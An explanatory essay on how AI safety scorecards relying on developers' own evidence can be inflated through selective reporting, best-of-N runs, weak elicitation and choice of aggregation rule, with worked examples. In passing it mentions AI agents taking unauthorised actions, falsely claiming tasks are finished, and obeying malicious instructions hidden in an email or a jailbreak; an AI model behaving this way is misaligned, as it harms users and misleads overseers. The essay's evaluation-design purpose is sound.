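# How safety scores built from AI developers' own evidence are gamed, and how to prevent it

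## What these scores are and where their evidence comes from

An AI safety score is a single number or letter grade for how safe an AI system is, or for how responsibly the company behind it behaves. Nobody can measure either of those directly. The organisations that publish such scores measure several narrower things instead, such as how often a model refuses to help with a weapon, or whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, and then combine the results. The combined figure is an *aggregate score*, each narrower measure is a *component* of it, and the formula that turns the components into the score is the *aggregation rule*. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

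S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the result on component i, and wᵢ is that component's weight in the total. The weights add up to 1.

RiskRubric is a public scorecard for AI models, launched in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes security standards for cloud computing and AI. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) gives the original weights as 25% for security, 20% each for reliability and privacy, 15% each for transparency and safety, and 5% for reputation. Suppose a model gets 60 points on security and 80 on everything else. If the score is a plain weighted sum, as these percentages suggest, the model gets 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 80 = 75. In June 2026, CSA announced new weights, which cut security to 20% and replace reputation with a component called "excessive agency". If the model gets 80 on that too, its score rises to 76, even though the model hasn't changed.

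Much of the evidence behind these scores comes from the companies being assessed. *Developer-supplied evidence* means test results, documents and survey answers that a developer produced or chose to hand over. Some scores depend on it much more than others.

### Why people want one number

The demand for these scores is easiest to document among buyers. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) traces the scorecard to complaints from chief information security officers, who must approve a model before their company's engineers may use it. They described engineers waiting, approvals piling up and risk decisions turning into guesswork. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) gives an example of the intended use. A developer asks to put a new model into a customer-facing chatbot, and the security team checks the model's report card against the team's minimum thresholds and adds monitoring where a grade is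 low.

Evidence of regulators' interest in these scores is thinner, and it comes from the scorers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) lists regulators among its intended readers, along with buyers and builders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies rather than models, asks regulators and policy staff how to make its indicators more useful to them. This shows a scorer seeking an official audience, but it doesn't show that officials have asked for a score. The press does like a single figure. Social Media Today's *Assessing the Safety of AI Projects [Infographic]* summarized an earlier edition of the institute's index, with one line on each of its six areas and one overall score per AI project.

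When a safety score decides purchases and makes headlines, developers have a reason to raise it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. How serious this problem is likely to be for a given score depends on which steps between the AI system and the score the developer controls.

### From the test to the scorer

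Before releasing a model, a developer might test whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. The result can then become one component of a safety score.

| Step | Who controls it | What the scorer gets to see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | The developer | The tests that the developer names, not those it considered and dropped |
| Choosing the model version, the settings and the number of attempts | The developer | Whatever the developer describes |
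| Running and marking the test | The developer, or an outside tester it has let in | Usually nothing at first hand |
| Deciding what to publish | The developer; the outside tester too, if its terms of access allow | The published figure and the text around it |
| Collecting the evidence | The scorer | Public documents, survey answers, press reports |
| Grading and combining | The scorer or its reviewers | All of the collected evidence |

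The second row covers what testers call *elicitation*, the effort to get the best performance out of a model by using better prompts, extra tools, or a version that has had its refusals removed. On a test of dangerous capabilities, weak elicitation makes the model look less capable and therefore safer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a published reporting standard, warns that such results can be only a lower bound on what a model could do. It also found that reporting practices varied considerably between developers. So the scorer often has to compare two companies that made different choices in the first two rows and described them in different levels of detail.

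This is an old complaint. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a set of common safety tests from a Stanford research centre, started from the observation that developers reported fairly standard results for their models' capabilities but largely did not for safety. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for safety, said that much of the laboratories' internal safety data remains private. Gray Swan had a reason to stress the gap because it was launching a public testing service, but its claim fits what the other two found.

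Using an outside tester changes fewer of these rows than one might expect. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet for an earlier edition of the index, contains an example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave outside organisations access to a model before release; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received an early snapshot. The testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could reproduce them and compare them with its own investigations. Anthropic then stated on its Transparency Hub, a part of its website, that it stored none of the outside testers' content under the access settings they used. Future of Life Institute staff quoted that statement in the sheet as consistent with what they had recorded in the previous edition. Nothing here suggests that the statement is untrue,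 but the scorer received this evidence about the independence of outside tests in the words of the company whose model was being tested.

### Who produces the evidence in three current scores

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies most heavily on what companies say about themselves. Its Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mainly from public company documents such as *system cards* (a developer's own account of a model's abilities, tests and limits), and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. Each domain score is the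 average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Overall scores range from 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic to 0.33 (F) for Mistral.

In the notation above, each of the six domains has a weight of one sixth. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, because each reviewer decides which matter most. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in each domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would carry 1/24 of the total and each of the ten information-sharing indicators 1/60. The institute defends the reviewers' freedom as a way of using expert judgement, but concedes that it is in tension with consistency between them. It also means that a developer that wants to raise its grade can't work out in advance how much a new document will help, and outsiders can't work out its effect afterwards.

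Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. The current-harms domain uses safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) built by researchers elsewhere, and the reviewers' harshest remarks there rest on lawsuits and reported incidents. In the other domains, the institute depends largely on what companies disclose. It acknowledges that companies control this information, so poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. The institute picked indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence, which leaves out things like spending on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

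Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and these five companies hold the top five places, though they may well also have more to report. The index also finds that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how those companies act, and it describes stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is in tension with the assumption that companies report truthfully. A pledge about future conduct is a different kind of claim from a test result, so it is possible to doubt one and accept the other, but a scorer who distrusts the pledges has some reason not to take the results on trust either.

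Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, by contrast runs the tests itself. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations, four of them public and one that the company developed to test whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Each model gets harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kind of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. Without the second share, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

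Developers cannot withhold bad results from this index, because they do not hold the results. They can still study four of the five evaluations beforehand, because those are public. Companies also influenced what the index covers. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, which Artificial Analysis says its industry partners identified as the most concerning, and those partners include NVIDIA and Microsoft, which release their own models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' online services, but it runs models with publicly downloadable weights on its own machines without added safety classifiers, so the index compares products with bare models.

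Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a similar project, although it lists results benchmark by benchmark. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data, test each new release and, by their own account, publish every result. Gray Swan pays for this public work itself and also does private evaluations for AI laboratories. When the operator runs every test, readers have to trust the operator, instead of the developer, to report every result.

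RiskRubric combины its own tests with evidence from developers. According to Sima, the platform at launch gave each model more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts, so most of the evidence did not come from the developers. But it also reviewed *model cards*, the developers' own short descriptions of their models, and graded transparency on what developers had published about data, training and licences. Transparency alone made up 15% of the score under the original weights.

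Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and Noma Security's *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025) says that a team led by those two organisations, with the security firms Harmonic Security and Haize Labs, ran the prompts. A reposted launch announcement, *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai*, credits Noma's technology with automating the tests. This agrees with Catteddu, who writes that the original version had a single evaluation engine and calls that a single point of failure. Version 2, which CSA planned for the third quarter of 2026, brings in engines from three partners: Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. CSA keeps control of the method. Each partner must keep its raw test records for audit and disclose when it scores its own or an affiliate's products.

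CSA calls these partners independent. They may be independent of the model developers, but at least one had a hand in the scoring method. Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, reports that Tumeryk helped develop the method and that its chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for version 2. This doesn't show that any grade is wrong, but it does mean that moving the tests away from the developer brings in somebody else's interests. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, argue more generally that an evaluator may build a test that measures what the evaluator cares about rather than what society wanted to know. They therefore add society as a third player to the usual model of evaluation, a game between a subject who wants to pass and an evaluator who wants the truth.

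### Improvement, falsehood and selection

Suppose a developer runs one refusal test under five settings, and its model refuses 91, 84, 88, 79 and 86 per cent of the harmful requests, an average of 85.6. If the developer retrains the model to refuse more harmful requests and all five figures rise, the higher score reflects a real improvement, which is what the scorer wants. If the developer reports 97, it has made a false statement. If it reports only the 91, it has said nothing false, but the scorer sees a figure more than five points above the model's average.

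Checking the reported figure exposes the 97 but not the 91, though people tend to call both cases "gaming" and propose that check for both. Anyone with access to the test log will find that it contains no result of 97. The 91 is in the log, so checking that figure alone will confirm it. Even the institute's generous assumption that every official report is accurate is therefore not enough to protect its index, because developers still choose which results to report.

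Laufer and colleagues describe the usual contrast in the research literature between a student who studies the material and one who learns test-taking tricks that raise the mark without improving their grasp of it. Both students change before the exam. Selective reporting differs because the developer can leave the system unchanged and choose, after all the tests are over, which part of its record the scorer sees.

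*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests mentioned above, names selective testing and disclosure among the faults of existing reports. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to show their systems in a good light, but describes selective disclosure as a general difficulty with governing through information. As a partial remedy, it proposes requiring a developer's model card, usage policy and licence to be consistent with one another, which should make selective disclosure harder to sustain. This is a sensible way to deal with contradictions, but it seems weaker against omissions, because leaving out a test creates no contradiction. The paper also recommends outside audits and independent benchmarks, which look better suited to dealing with omissions.

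All reports leave things out, and it would be unfair to treat every omission as a trick. *Selective reporting* here means choosing what to report after seeing, or being able to guess, how it will affect the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* offers two innocent explanations for common omissions: the developers may not have thought the items important at the time, or some practical constraint may have discouraged them from reporting them. When a developer has good reason not to publish everything, the paper suggests giving the full details to an independent third party. A scorer who has only the published report usually cannot tell an innocent omission from a bad result that someone chose to leave out.

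## Listing the ways a score can be raised without making the system safer

Suppose a safety score is made of ten equally weighted tests, each marked from 0 to 100. The scorer averages whatever results a developer reports, as long as there are at least five. Developer A ran all ten tests and got 90, 88, 85, 80, 78, 70, 60, 45, 30 and 14, which average 64. Developer B got 70 on every test.

If both developers report everything, B scores six points higher than A. If A reports only its best five results, its score rises to 84.2. B can't raise its score this way, because any selection of its results averages 70. A therefore ranks first despite its lower true average, even though every number it reported is accurate.

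A doesn't even have to leave out half of its results. It overtakes B as soon as it drops the worst two.

| Number of results A reports | A's score | Score predicted by the formula below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| 8 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| 7 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| 6 | 81.8 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 84.2 | 83.9 |

The formula applies to any developer whose results roughly follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the developer reports only the top fraction q of its results, their mean is

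μ + σ φ(z_q) / q

Here z_q is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction q of the area above it, and φ(z_q) is the height of the curve at that point. When q is one half, z_q is 0 and φ(0) is 0.399, so the gain is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.8 standard deviations. A's ten results have a standard deviation of 24.9, so the formula gives 64 + 19.9 = 83.9, close to the actual 84.2. The formula is a little less accurate in the middle rows because A's two or three worst results are further below its average than a normal curve would put them.

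The gain from selection grows in proportion to σ, so a model with a few severe weaknesses gains a lot, while one that is equally good at everything gains nothing. This is a problem for a safety score because buyers most need to know about the severe weaknesses.

Besides dropping finished results, A can raise its score through its choices about what to test, how to test it, and how to write its documents.

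### Choosing which tests to run

A could also get its 84.2 by never running the five weak tests, but it would have to know beforehand which five those were. Developers often have some idea from earlier versions of the same model or from informal trials, but their guesses will be imperfect. If the correlation between A's guesses and the true results is ρ, the gain in the formula shrinks to ρσφ(z_q)/q. With a correlation of 0.5, A gains about 10 points instead of 20 and scores 74 on average, which still beats B. If its guesses are uncorrelated with the results, A gains nothing on average.

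A developer can also change a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, into open-ended ones. It disclosed the change and explained that this made the test harder and more realistic, which is a good reason. But a harder test of dangerous capabilities makes the model look safer, just as weak elicitation does. Other reports have significantly modified public benchmarks without clearly explaining what changed. Even swapping a test for an equivalent variant can lower a measured harm score.

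Not running a test is the hardest of the developer's choices to detect, because it leaves no entry in any log. An auditor with full access to the developer's records would find nothing missing. An outsider can only compare the developer's list of tests with the lists other developers report, or with the developer's own list for its previous model. A test that disappears from one system card to the next is worth asking about, though there may be an innocent reason, such as every recent model getting full marks on it.

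### Choosing the model version and the settings

Suppose A's 14 comes from a test run on the bare model. A then adds a filter that screens harmful requests, repeats the test and gets 80. Its true average rises from 64 to 70.6, just above B's. If every user gets the model with the filter, the product has improved and the scorer should credit it. If A also offers the model without the filter, or if users soon learn to get round it, the 80 overstates the safety of the system some people will be using.

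Some developers report results only from models that already have their safeguards on, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists among the known faults of model reports. This makes the models look less dangerous than they might be once somebody finds a *jailbreak*, a prompt that defeats the safeguards. The gain in score depends on how much of the model's good behaviour comes from the safeguards, so there is no general formula for it. In the earlier example, results on one refusal test ranged from 79 to 91 across five settings, so the choice of setting could raise the score by up to 12 points.

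The developer may even test a model that it doesn't release. Meta did something like this in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters. They then added the version that the public could download. The original entry's name included the word "Experimental", but a reader of the ranking would have had to notice it and know what it meant.

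If a report names the exact model tested and says which safeguards were on, an outsider can check whether the public gets the same version and settings. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had a rule covering part of this. A developer that wants its model on the ranking before release must confirm in writing that it intends to release an identical one. If the released model differs, the site removes it until it has been re-evaluated. The same policy let developers choose a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, but the current version no longer contains that permission.

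### Running a test many times

A language model's answers are partly random, so its score varies slightly each time it takes the same test. If a test has 100 questions and the model has an 80% chance of passing each, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. A developer can exploit this by running the test N times and reporting only the best run, which is called *best-of-N selection*.

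If a test's scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 6.2 points when the standard deviation is 4 points. Each further run adds less. The best of two runs is on average 2.3 points above the mean, the best of five 4.7 and the best of fifty 9.0. Short tests are easier to exploit because their scores vary more. A 25-question test has twice the standard deviation of a 100-question test, so picking the best run raises the score by twice as much.

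Now suppose that A reports all ten tests but picks the best of ten runs for each. Every result rises by about 6.2 points, so A scores 70.2 to B's 70. A scorer who checks for missing results will find none. If B did the same, it would score 76.2 and take the lead again, so a scorer who tolerates the practice pressures honest developers to adopt it.

Averaging over many tests limits the gain from picking the best results only if the selection comes after the averaging. Suppose the scorer accepts only complete runs, in which the model takes all ten tests in one go. A can still do ten complete runs and submit the one with the best average, but in each run bad luck on some tests will partly cancel good luck on others. The standard deviation of a ten-test average is 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, so picking the best of ten such averages adds only about 1.9 points. A would score 65.9 and stay behind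 B. If A instead picks its best result on each test separately, good luck tends to raise every test score, and averaging those scores doesn't reduce the gain.

The figure of 1.9 applies when luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the others. If the ten runs come from ten different versions of the model, some versions may do better on every test, and picking the best complete run can then gain more than 1.9. If scores on all ten tests rose and fell together, picking the best run would gain the full 6.2.

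The developer's logs can reveal best-of-N selection because they contain the other nine runs. Rerunning the tests can also reveal it, because the same good luck is unlikely to recur. If someone else ran A's ten tests once more, the new average would be about 6.2 points lower. The averages from two honest single runs would typically differ by less than 2 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a drop of that size. A 6-point drop on a single test would be very weak evidence of selection.

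### What happened on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of best-of-N selection in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by how much people prefer them and so measures capability, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. They disclose this and explain that they became suspicious when one of Cohere's models appeared before voters less often than competing models. The study was later presented at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

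The site let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the results privately, and publish only the model they chose to release. The public data left out these private tests. To count them, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They found 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google before Gemma 3. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. This method can miscount because models can be wrong about their own origins, and several of the site's own experimental systems answered that OpenAI had trained them. The site's operators disputed much of the study in their reply, but they didn't dispute the count of 27.

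Singh and colleagues first show that picking the best of several noisy ratings inflates the expected rating. Let F(x) be the probability that one rating falls below x. The probability that all N ratings fall below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best rating is therefore more likely than a single rating to exceed any such x, and its expected value is higher by the area between the curves F(x) and F(x)^N. This holds for any distribution with some spread and any N of two or more.

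The proof doesn't give the size of the effect, so they simulated it. They drew the ratings of N variants from a normal distribution around 1200 points, kept the highest, and averaged over 100 repetitions for each N from 1 to 50. Choosing the best of ten variants added about 100 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants. The simulation can't establish whether real variants differ that much, because the spread is an input.

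The live experiment is better evidence, though it is small. In March 2025, Cohere submitted the same model twice under different labels. One entry was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. These gaps somewhat overstate the gain from submitting twice, because a developer that submitted only once would sometimes have got the higher rating anyway. Keeping the better entry gained about 8 points over the average of the two in the first case and 19 in the second.

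Private testing also gave developers more data to train on, because those with more variants on the site received more of the questions that people asked there. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of this data. When its share of the training mix rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Unlike selection, this training changes the model itself, but it mostly improves performance on the kind of question used in the ranking, with limited gains on other tasks.

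In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, rejects the simulation's result, arguing that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily. It estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also argues that results on ArenaHard don't carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

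LMArena points out that the two identical entries have overlapping margins of error, ±27 points for one and roughly ±20 for the other, so there is no evidence that they differ in quality. That is true, but the experiment was meant to find out how much a developer could gain from luck alone. If ±27 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 14 points, and the best of ten identical entries would score about 21 points above their average. This is more than LMArena's own estimate, presumably because Cohere's entries had collected fewer votes.

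LMArena's other argument is stronger. People keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky start fades as new votes come in. Any lasting advantage must come from voters really preferring the chosen variant, and LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The operators had first replied by stressing that the site publishes scores only for models that developers release. This did not satisfy Willison, who thought they had skipped the most interesting point, that developers could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the winner. He also thought the public could have learned something from the hidden scores about how well those developers were doing.

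Both of LMArena's defences are weaker for a safety score. A figure in a system card collects no new votes that could correct a lucky result, so the error remains until somebody repeats the test. And while the variant people prefer is by definition the better one in a preference ranking, a variant that does best on a set of safety tests may not be any safer outside them.

LMArena did change its rules. In its reply, it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel. LMArena's (2025) policy of 8 September covers every privately tested model, but requires only "enough" new votes, without giving a number. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current policy under the organisation's shortened name, keeps this rule and also forbids stopping the test of a public model once it has begun.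 But developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for every result to be published permanently and for a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time, but the policy includes neither.

This may soon matter for safety too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the launch of an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026. The index uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is finished. Arena collects this evidence itself, so developers cannot drop individual results, but its general policy on private variants makes no stated exception for the index.

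### Choosing which results to report

After testing, the developer chooses which results to report. The simplest example is A reporting only its best five results out of ten. If the scorer fixed the list of tests beforehand, it can see that results are missing and publish each developer's *coverage*, the share of the score's total weight for which the developer supplied a result. B's coverage would be 100% and A's would be 50%. If the scorer publishes only the averages, readers will see only 84.2 and 70. Without a fixed list, nobody can calculate coverage, because nobody knows how many tests there should have been.

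Outside testing doesn't automatically remove this choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers and evaluators may disagree about which findings belong in a published summary, and that such disputes can delay publication or lead to relevant context being left out. For its Frontier Risk Report, however, the evaluation organisation METR got non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four allowed it to publish without their approval.

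There is much less public evidence of developers selecting safety results in this way than there is for Chatbot Arena. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in 2025, uses examples from capability benchmarks to show companies testing several variants or comparing their models with rivals' outdated scores. It treats the spread of these practices to safety tests as a future possibility. The one form of selection it describes in safety evaluations themselves is reporting results only for models with safeguards.

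The clearest case involving a named developer is xAI's release of its model Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had committed in writing to sharing evaluation results (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The same paper reports that a draft of xAI's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. We can't tell from this why xAI removed the thresholds, but a reader of the final version would not learn that the company had once proposed them and that the model had exceeded them.

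Outsiders discovered both facts by comparing an earlier promise or draft that xAI had published with what followed. Without such a record, a system card with three bad results removed looks just like a complete one. The shortage of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that companies rarely leave out bad results, and it is no evidence that they often do. A scorer who suspects a particular company needs more than a general argument about incentives.

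### Writing the documents

Some components of a score are grades for *artefacts*, the documents and records that a developer offers as evidence, and a developer can raise these grades by writing. The easiest way is to supply a document when the scorer checks only that it exists. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. Points for having a card would therefore hardly separate one developer from another. Points for a safety section would separate them, but many such sections consist of general warnings that the model may produce harmful content, which a developer could write without running any tests. These sections don't describe how anyone tested the model or where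 it failed.

The researchers counted keywords to measure how thoroughly developers covered safety. This is a reasonable way to describe 500 documents whose writers didn't know about the count, but if a scorer graded cards that way, developers would start adding the keywords. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting published test results in one common format, similarly warns that developers may cite a high score on its completeness measure as evidence of a good evaluation, when it measures only how fully they documented the evaluation.

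A more careful grader reads what the document commits the company to. Stelling and colleagues did this for twelve safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

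Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. They suggest that closing this gap could make systems substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. Someone designing a score can't take that assumption for granted, and needs to know how much of the 33-point gain a company could get by changing only the wording of its framework.

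A company could get the full score through the text of its framework alone. The graders looked only at that text, and they gave credit for the presence of a commitment regardless of its quality. They acknowledge that a company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything, or for promising outside audits even if it then hired auditors who lack expertise or independence. For every company and criterion, they also published the passages they relied on, their reasons and their suggestions for improvement. Publishing this lets others check the grades and helps companies that want to improve, but it also gives a company that only wants a higher grade most of the text it needs.

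But a company has to make firm promises to score well, because the graders gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Some of the best provisions also describe what the company already does. The gap between the median and the best available text is largest in governance, at 55 points, compared with 33 for risk treatment, 31 for risk identification and 11 for risk analysis. Since each area has a quarter of the weight, governance accounts for about 14 points of the overall 33-point gap. Governance provisions include having an executive in charge of risk and involving internal auditors. A company that claims these without having them has made a false statement, and someone with access to the company could find that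 out fairly easily. Promises about what the company will do when a future model crosses some threshold are harder to check, because nobody can test them until that happens.

The results give some indication of how much wording affects scores. In this study Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at a wider range of safety practices, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes its risk modelling in more detail, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The two projects measured different things, so the gap does not isolate the effect of wording. It does show that a company can match a competitor when scored on its documents and still be far behind on a broader assessment.

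G42 got the third-highest score, 24%. The graders disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. G42 may have scored well because SaferAI persuaded it to adopt better practices, or because SaferAI knew what a good framework should contain, and the score doesn't show which. Even with that help, G42 got less than half of what the best provisions would have earned, so a company that wanted the full gain would have to promise much more than G42 did.

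Anyone who keeps the old versions of a document can see how it was rewritten. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of several frameworks and found commitments that had become weaker or less specific without a clear explanation. They write that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. The same comparison would show if a company had suddenly made its framework firmer after a scorer published its criteria, but not whether anything else in the company had changed.

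## Choosing how to combine the results

A scorer could combine the results using the mean, the median (the middle result), a trimmed mean (here, the average without the highest and lowest results), the geometric mean (for ten results, the tenth root of their product) or the minimum. The table applies each rule to Developer A's ten results, to the nine that remain if A omits its result of 14, and to its best five. Developer B got 70 on every test, so it scores 70 under every rule.

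| Rule | All ten results | Without the 14 | Best five | Gain from reporting only the best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 20 |
| Median | 74 | 78 | 85 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean | 67 | 72.3 | 84.3 | 17 |
| Geometric mean | 56.5 | 66.0 | 84.1 | 28 |
| Minimum | 14 | 30 | 78 | 64 |

If both developers report everything, B leads under every rule except the median. A's median would still be 74 even if its four worst results were all zero. If A reports only its best five results, it leads under every rule.

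No other kind of average would put B back in front, because A's lowest reported result is 78 and B's are all 70. Any rule that uses only the reported results, and returns a figure no lower than the lowest and no higher than the highest, gives A at least 78 and B exactly 70, whatever the weights. A plain sum would put B ahead by 700 to 421, but only because it counts every missing result as zero, which is a choice about how to treat missing results rather than how to combine the reported ones.

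The rule still matters because it determines how clearly a severe weakness shows when developers report everything, and how much they gain by hiding it. Unfortunately, the two increase together. The minimum shows A's worst weakness most clearly, but it is also the rule under which A gains most by leaving that weakness out.

### Why robust statistics don't help

Statisticians call the median and the trimmed mean *robust* because a few wrong values cannot move them far. If a clerk typed A's 90 as 900, the mean of the ten results would jump from 64 to 145, but the median would stay at 74 and the trimmed mean at 67. If fewer than half of the values are wrong, the median stays within the range of the correct ones, so it looks like a defence against cheating.

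But selective reporting removes correct values from the data rather than adding wrong ones. A's best five results all lie between 78 and 90, much closer together than the full ten, so a rule that discounts outliers has none to discount. The outliers in the full record are the 14 and the 30, the results a buyer most needs to see, and a trimmed mean discards the 14 even when A reports it.

### Compensation, and caps that limit it

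An aggregation rule allows *compensation* if a good result on one component can offset a bad one on another. Under an equally weighted mean, one extra point on any test makes up for one point lost on any other. The geometric mean allows less compensation because it depends on proportional changes. Adding one point to A's score of 14 raises the geometric mean about six times as much as adding one point to A's score of 90, and a zero on any test makes the whole score zero. The minimum allows no compensation.

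Whether a high score on one component should be allowed to offset a low score on another depends on what the components measure. If two tests measure the same thing, such as refusal of harmful requests in two languages, averaging them is reasonable for many purposes. It is much harder to argue that good privacy protection makes up for helping with a weapon.

A scorer can keep a weighted sum and add a *cap*, a limit on the total that applies when a critical component is bad enough. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) does this in a tool for evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. The tool scores ten components from 0 to 100 and adds them up with weights between 6% and 15%, with security at 8%. Before any cap, an agent with 10 on security and 95 on everything else would get 0.92 × 95 + 0.08 × 10 = 88.2, which looks excellent.

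The cap prevents this. If an agent scores 29.9 or less on security, tool faithfulness (whether it accurately reports what its tools returned) or execution integrity (whether it followed the expected course of action), its total cannot exceed 30. The agent in the example drops from 88.2 to 30.

Nag and colleagues tried this on five models and nine tasks. The cap took effect in five of the 45 runs. Two of those were GPT-5's, one on a task with malicious instructions hidden in an email and the other on a jailbreak. But each model's final score is the unweighted average of its nine task scores, and GPT-5 averaged 95 on the other seven tasks, so it still finished second with 80.6. The cap kept high component scores from offsetting a critical failure within a task, but averaging let high scores on other tasks offset it. A scorer who wants a critical failure to show in the published figure has to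 apply the cap to that figure.

The results are weak evidence for ranking the models, because each model did each task only once and the judge that marked every run, Claude Sonnet 5, was also the top scorer, with 95.1. But they do show how a composite score can mix unsafe behaviour with lack of ability. Sarvam 105B scored 57.6 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 45.7, although the tool classified Sarvam as knowingly carrying out unsafe instructions on four tasks and Llama on only two. Llama more often failed because it couldn't do the task. A buyer worried about attacks might well prefer Llama despite its lower score.

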